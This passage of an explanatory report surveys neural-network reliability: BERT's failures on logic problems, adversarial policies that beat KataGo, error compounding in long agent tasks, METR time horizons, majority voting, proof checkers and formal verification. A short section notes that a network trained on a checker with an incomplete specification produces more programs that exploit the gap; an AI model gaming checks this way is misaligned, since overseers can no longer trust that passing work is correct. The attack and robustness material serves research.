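Far fewer examples are needed if they are chosen well. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on binary inputs of length d, a maximum-margin classifier can learn the rule exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. Here that is 202 examples instead of hundreds of trillions. But choosing them requires knowing the rule, and a general-purpose network would need more examples. Training adds a further delay because gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution very slowly, as Soudry and colleagues proved and György and colleagues confirmed for this task in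 a simulation.

### Reasoning problems from two sources

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a gap similar to the one in the number-comparison task when they tested BERT, a 2018 language model, on short logic problems. Each problem had a list of facts, a list of rules and a question. For example, if Alice is frail and frail people are grumpy, is Alice grumpy? The adjectives had no meaning beyond the rules, and the hardest problems took six steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every such problem. The approximation error was therefore zero, and the experiment could test whether training finds a solution known to exist.

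Two methods generated the problems. The rule-first method picked random facts and rules, then worked out the answers. The label-first method picked random answers, then chose facts and rules that fitted them. Both methods could produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. Each supplied 560,000 problems, split between training and testing. The table shows accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem requires.

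| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Modified label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

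György and colleagues describe the result as a fall to chance level, which is about half of the answers right. That fits the worst columns, but the network still solved almost all problems that needed no reasoning steps. Training on both kinds of problem together did not help for long. After a small change to the label-first method, accuracy on the hardest problems fell to 55.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to statistical clues in the data. For instance, a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules, so a network can do better than guessing by counting them. Balancing the data can remove that clue, but many others remain, and removing them all at once would take too much computation. The clues follow from logic itself rather than from careless data collection.

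A network that starts with a perfect solution can still lose it during training. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guy Van den Broeck in which further training on next-token prediction destroyed a solution that had been set exactly. The same thing happened to the squaring network on the spheres.

Changing the task helped far more than mixing the data. György and colleagues trained a newer type of language model on rule-first problems and had it write out each step, adding one new fact at a time. The model then only had to learn a single step and repeat it, instead of doing all the steps at once. Its accuracy was 100% on rule-first problems and 99.9% on label-first ones. The failure nearly disappeared, although an error rate of 0.1% still falls short of exact learning.

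Their other examples of failure are also ageing. One is a 0.6% success rate on travel planning by GPT-4, a model from 2023. They concede that newer models often fix at least some of the reported problems, but point out that people keep finding new ones of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score suggests that models can now carry out long deductions, although it does not prove exact learning.

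György and colleagues accept that existing methods may be working and could remove all practically important errors without a new goal. But they argue that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic, and that naming the goal would speed up progress. The first argument is strong for systems that act without checks, but much weaker where something else would catch the mistake.

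Exactness is hard to verify. Checking the 50-digit comparison on every input, for example, would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests. Formal proofs might replace some of these tests, and developers can aim for exactness even when they can't confirm they have reached it.

Another proposal is to leave the deduction to a conventional program, which follows its rules without error. This works well when the problem already comes in a formal language, as in chess. Otherwise a learned system has to translate it first, and if the translation is wrong, the program proves the wrong statement. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that translated correctly 76% of the time on the kind of problem it had trained on and 46% of the time on another kind.

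### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

The board game Go is a good test of whether great average skill removes worst-case errors. The rules are exact, each player has a limited choice of moves, and the best programs have been far stronger than people for years. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and learns by playing against itself.

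Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The opponent learned from the results of repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat it. Its main trick is to steer KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring while KataGo misjudges the danger. The trick also worked against other leading programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer.

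The developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from such positions, which stopped the original attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original opponent in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new opponents against this defence and two others. One of the others alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the win rates of the new opponents that used a ring attack. "Visits" measure how much the program searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary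 by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program | Defence | Visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice on known ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice on known ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
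| Vision transformer | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Every program lost often to a weak player trained specifically against it. The rows don't rank the defences, because each program faced a different opponent. The opponent in the fifth row used 26% as much computation as its target. Another attacker used less than 5%, and won 81% of its games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4% when it searched with 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder when KataGo searched more.

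The new rings differed from the old ones mainly in size, position and the stones inside them. People find all of them about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not apply what they had learned from one variant to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This trick beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

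The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the usual type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see a well-executed ring attack, so misjudging rings hardly hurts its results in training. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents and think a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust. The main obstacle is that finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

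In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported. He had called winning an even game "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He concentrated on securing territory in the deciding game, and neither report mentions a ring attack. The match therefore tested KataGo's ordinary strength and gives little indication of whether it still misjudges rings.

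*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) also reports that card-game agents of similar strength can differ in robustness. Agents that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one run per defence, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Broader data and larger models

Many developers expect such gaps to shrink as models grow and are trained on broader data. D'Amour and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated their ImageNet experiment with BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

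| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT improved much more on the unfamiliar images than on the ordinary ones. It still misclassified almost half of the ObjectNet photographs, and on images with altered contrast its copies varied more than those of ResNet-50. Both networks date from 2020 or earlier, so current models may well do better. The networks also differ in both size and training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped more.

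The content of added data can matter more than the amount. If half of the tanks in the training set had miswired lights, the light would be right only half of the time. The pushes on its weight would cancel exactly, and the classifier would get every tank right after the first update. In the experiment with hair colour, a method that used information about the photographs' groups reached 87.8% on the worst group. This was higher than the result from the penalty on large scores, and average accuracy was about the same. But this approach requires knowing which misleading links to break. The mixture of logic problems broke some and left others in place. In Go, the developers knew about the rings and added examples of them, but new opponents still found rings that the program misjudged.

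## How errors add up in long tasks, and how systems contain them

An error rate usually describes single answers. But a language model working as an agent carries out a task through a long series of actions, and one wrong action can spoil everything that follows. A model with an excellent error rate on separate questions can therefore fail at most long tasks. Developers can make the model more accurate, or build a system around it that catches errors before they spread.

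### From one step to a thousand

Suppose a task has n steps and each step goes wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the task succeeds only when every step does:

chance of success = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Steps | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step | 0.01% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

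When each step has an error rate of p, half of all attempts succeed at a length of about 0.693/p steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks small on an ordinary test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues drew attention to this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They also found that language models fail on tasks with many steps even when the prompt contains a correct plan, so bad planning does not explain all the failures.

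The formula underestimates the chance of success when the agent can repair its mistakes. If the agent corrects 90% of them, an error rate of 0.1% per step effectively becomes 0.01%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The formula also underestimates success when errors are concentrated in a few attempts. Suppose one attempt in ten has an error rate of 1% per step and the other nine have none. The average is still 0.1%, but 90% of the attempts succeed.

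### How long a task can be

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length it is expected to complete four times out of five. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

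Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should therefore be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, which makes the 50% horizon about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon.

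For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the later Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

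A ratio above 3.1 means that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. An AI model with such a ratio does better than the constant rate predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. For anyone who needs reliable results, the 50% horizon therefore overstates the length of task the AI can handle by even more than the half-life model suggests.

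However, the ratio for a single model is weak evidence. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mention the difficulty of measurement in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

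The pattern across many models is more informative. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. It used a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here t is the task length, λ sets the scale and k sets the shape. With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it appears to fall as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37, so their success fell even more slowly with length. In the original data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would complete 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, though mixing people of different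 ability would produce a similar curve.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a task's length like an opponent's chess rating. On this view, a longer task is harder as a whole, and isn't necessarily a longer chain of equally hard steps. In the simplest version, a model with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), so its 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon. The predictions for a model with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon show that the choice of curve matters most at high success rates.

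| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | Rating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 12 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | 3 minutes |

All three exceed the measured 27 minutes at 80%, and at 99% they differ by up to a factor of 17. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons, which matter for much useful work, are deeply uncertain.

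### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The overall failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even when each task has a constant failure rate, if some tasks are harder than others. An agent that has survived the first hour of a given task is less likely to fail in the second only if the failure rate falls within that task.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling their length would square the success rate, giving 21%. Differences in difficulty could explain why the actual figure is higher. Suppose half of the shorter tasks are easy, with an 83% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 9% chance, for an average of 46%. Doubling the length of every task at a constant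 failure rate lowers the two chances to 69% and 1%, which average 35%.

This split is invented to fit the figures, but real success rates differ widely between tasks. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a single success curve of the usual kind, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Running every task more than once provides the missing information. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour version is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour version, so the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the share of two-hour tasks that a single run completes. Double success at one hour should be more common than that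 if the rate rises during a task, and less common if it falls.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. In the main analyses, no model showed a clearly falling failure rate. The five most capable models in the older data release showed signs of a rising one. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. On tasks with measured human times, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

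The test relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that repeated runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rise could also mean that tasks get harder for a model faster than they get longer for a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task to settle this. Until then, it is unsafe to assume that an agent becomes more reliable the longer it works.

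### Voting, and the errors that copies share

A simple way to contain errors is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. Suppose three copies each err 1% of the time, independently. The majority can only be wrong if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

Three times the computation thus makes errors more than thirty times rarer. With five copies, the rate falls to about one in 100,000.

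Most of this gain disappears if the copies share errors. Suppose that on 0.5% of questions all copies give the same wrong answer, for example because the same false claim appeared often in their training data. On the remaining questions, each copy is independently wrong about 0.5% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 1%. The majority of three is now wrong on 0.51% of the questions, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.5%.

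Voting can also make errors more likely, because it favours the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer to a question, the majority vote of three copies is wrong about 65% of the time, and the majority vote of a very large number of copies is almost always wrong.

Using different models instead of copies of one model should reduce shared errors, but perhaps not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time on questions with four options. The errors were correlated, and the correlation was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the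 same developer or with the same base architecture.

Better models make fewer errors, but the errors they still make are more alike. This makes voting less reliable. It also weakens systems in which one model judges another's work, because the judge may share the mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may sometimes have good reason to choose the same ones. But a shared mistake does the same damage to a majority vote whatever its cause.

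### A million moves without an error

Voting works best on small steps, where answers are easy to compare and a wrong one has not yet affected the rest of the task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on every move of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

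Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. Each call included the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The calls left out the rest of the game's history, so it could not cause errors.

For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each call errs with probability p and all errors agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, then a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

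1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Required lead | 0.1% error per call | 1% error per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | over 99.99% | 99% |

Most of the model's answers had an error rate of the order of 0.1%, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

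A lead of three votes requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task, because at an error rate of 0.1% each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer. A task a thousand times longer would therefore need a lead only one vote larger. The method depends on splitting the task into single moves. At the same error rate, a call that had to produce 10,000 moves at once would get them all right only once in about 22,000 attempts, so it would take an enormous number of calls before any answer gained the required lead.

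The small steps also let the researchers use a cheap model. More advanced reasoning models would have cost more in total even if they had never made a mistake, because each call is more expensive.

The main danger was shared errors, where separate runs fail on the same move. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two independent runs never did this. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. The system reduced this problem by discarding any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model was stuck in a loop of confused reasoning. Repairing badly formatted answers, as developers often do, would have let more shared errors through.

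The result comes from one complete run. By the 3/n rule, a million moves without an error put the system's error rate per move below about three in a million, but at that rate only one run in twenty would succeed. The voting gives better evidence that the success was not luck. The number of undecided moves shrank exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts, and even a simpler rule that chose the first answer to reach three votes would have solved the puzzle.

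The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied a correct strategy, so each step had one right answer that the model was very likely to give. The position of the disks was all the information each call needed, and a program could compare answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably. They distinguish this from insight, the search for a good plan, where several answers may be reasonable and some of the uncertainty may be irreducible. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also let models split up the task themselves, with promising results.

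Decomposition with voting can therefore make random slips as rare as the developer wants, if the developer pays for enough votes. It doesn't correct steps on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer, and it doesn't fix a mistaken plan. Many tasks, such as negotiating a contract or diagnosing a rare illness, may not break down into steps that a model can do correctly without seeing the whole task.

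### Checking what a network proposes

Voting compares a network's answers with one another, whereas a checker tests each answer against a rule. A checker works better when an answer is easier to check than to find. To factorise a large number, for example, a network may have to guess many times, but multiplying the proposed factors shows at once whether a guess is right.

Suppose a network solves a certain kind of problem correctly in 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. The checker doesn't make the network more accurate, but it keeps the system from returning wrong answers. The system needs 100 attempts on average to return a correct answer, and it returns nothing if the network cannot solve the problem at all.

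If the checker accepts even a small share of wrong answers, the guarantee no longer holds. If it accepts 1% of them, nearly half of the answers that pass will be wrong, because wrong attempts are 99 times as common as right ones.

For some outputs, the checker can try every case. If a network writes a program that takes a 16-bit number, a computer can test all 65,536 possible inputs in moments. If the program takes two 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all would take almost 600 years at a billion tests per second.

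A mathematical proof can cover all of these cases at once. In a formal language such as Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by a fixed set of rules, and a program called a proof checker confirms that it does. If the rules are sound and the checker has no bug, a false statement can't pass, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a neural network or a random search.

A proof checker can also handle proofs too long for anyone to read. According to *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, the AI model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof originally had 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If this report is right, readers who trust the checker don't need to read every line of either version. They do need to read the theorem's statement and the definitions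 it uses, because the checker cannot verify that these correctly express the Riemann hypothesis.

A checker enforces only the specification, which is the formal statement of what an output has to satisfy, so a wrong output can still pass if the specification is incomplete. Suppose a program has to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

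More attempts don't help if the specification has a gap that lets wrong programs pass. If the network writes a correct sorting program in 1% of its attempts and one that exploits the gap in 5%, then five out of six programs that pass are wrong. Training the network on the checker's verdict would make the wrong programs even more common, as with any faulty reward. When a network also translates the user's request into the formal specification, it can introduce errors there, as the translation system that György and colleagues cite often did.

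A specification can also be correct but deliberately incomplete. In the Towers of Hanoi, a simple program can reject every illegal move, but it would accept a legal move that leads away from the solution. The check removes one class of errors with very little computation and leaves the rest to voting or a stricter check.

### Verifying a network over its whole range

Checking a network's outputs one at a time does not make the network itself more reliable. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small network meets a specification on every input in a given range. Unlike the certificates for small changes to an image, such a proof does not depend on a particular starting input.

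Suppose a network controls the heating of a water tank. Its input is the temperature x, between −20 and 20 °C, and its output is the heating power in kilowatts:

power = 0.4 × ReLU(5 − x) − 0.3 × ReLU(−5 − x)

Each ReLU unit outputs either zero or a value that changes linearly with temperature. The first unit switches on below 5 °C and the second below −5 °C, so the power follows one straight line from −20 to −5 °C, another from −5 to 5 °C, and a third from 5 to 20 °C.

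| Temperature | −20 °C | −5 °C | 0 °C | 5 °C | 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 5.5 kW | 4 kW | 2 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW |

A straight line reaches its highest and lowest values at its ends, so these five values prove that the power never exceeds 6 kW in the range and is at least 2 kW at every temperature from −20 to 0 °C. Random tests could not prove either statement, no matter how many were run.

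The work of verifying a network grows quickly with the network's size. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations cannot occur, but a verification program has to rule them out.

A method that needs less computation calculates the range of each unit separately. In the heating network, the first unit lies between 0 and 25 and the second between 0 and 15, so the power is at most 0.4 × 25, or 10 kW. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 6 kW limit, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same temperature. Dividing the temperature range into 40 one-degree intervals lowers the bound to 5.8 kW, which proves the limit. But with five inputs instead of one, the same division would produce 40⁵ regions, or about 100 million, and a photograph has thousands of inputs.

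A network designed for its task can be much easier to verify. Gilmer and colleagues trained a squaring network on the two spheres, and checking whether its 500 coefficients fall within a certain range shows whether it classifies all of the infinitely many points on the spheres correctly.

Formal verification can remove an entire class of errors from the network itself, including errors too rare for any test to find. It requires a small or specially designed network and a specification written in terms of the network's inputs. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a cat, so photograph recognition has no complete specification to verify. The heating network's proof covers only how it responds to the numbers it receives, not whether those numbers are accurate. If the thermometer sticks at 20 °C while the water freezes, the network will keep the heating off, as its specification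 requires.
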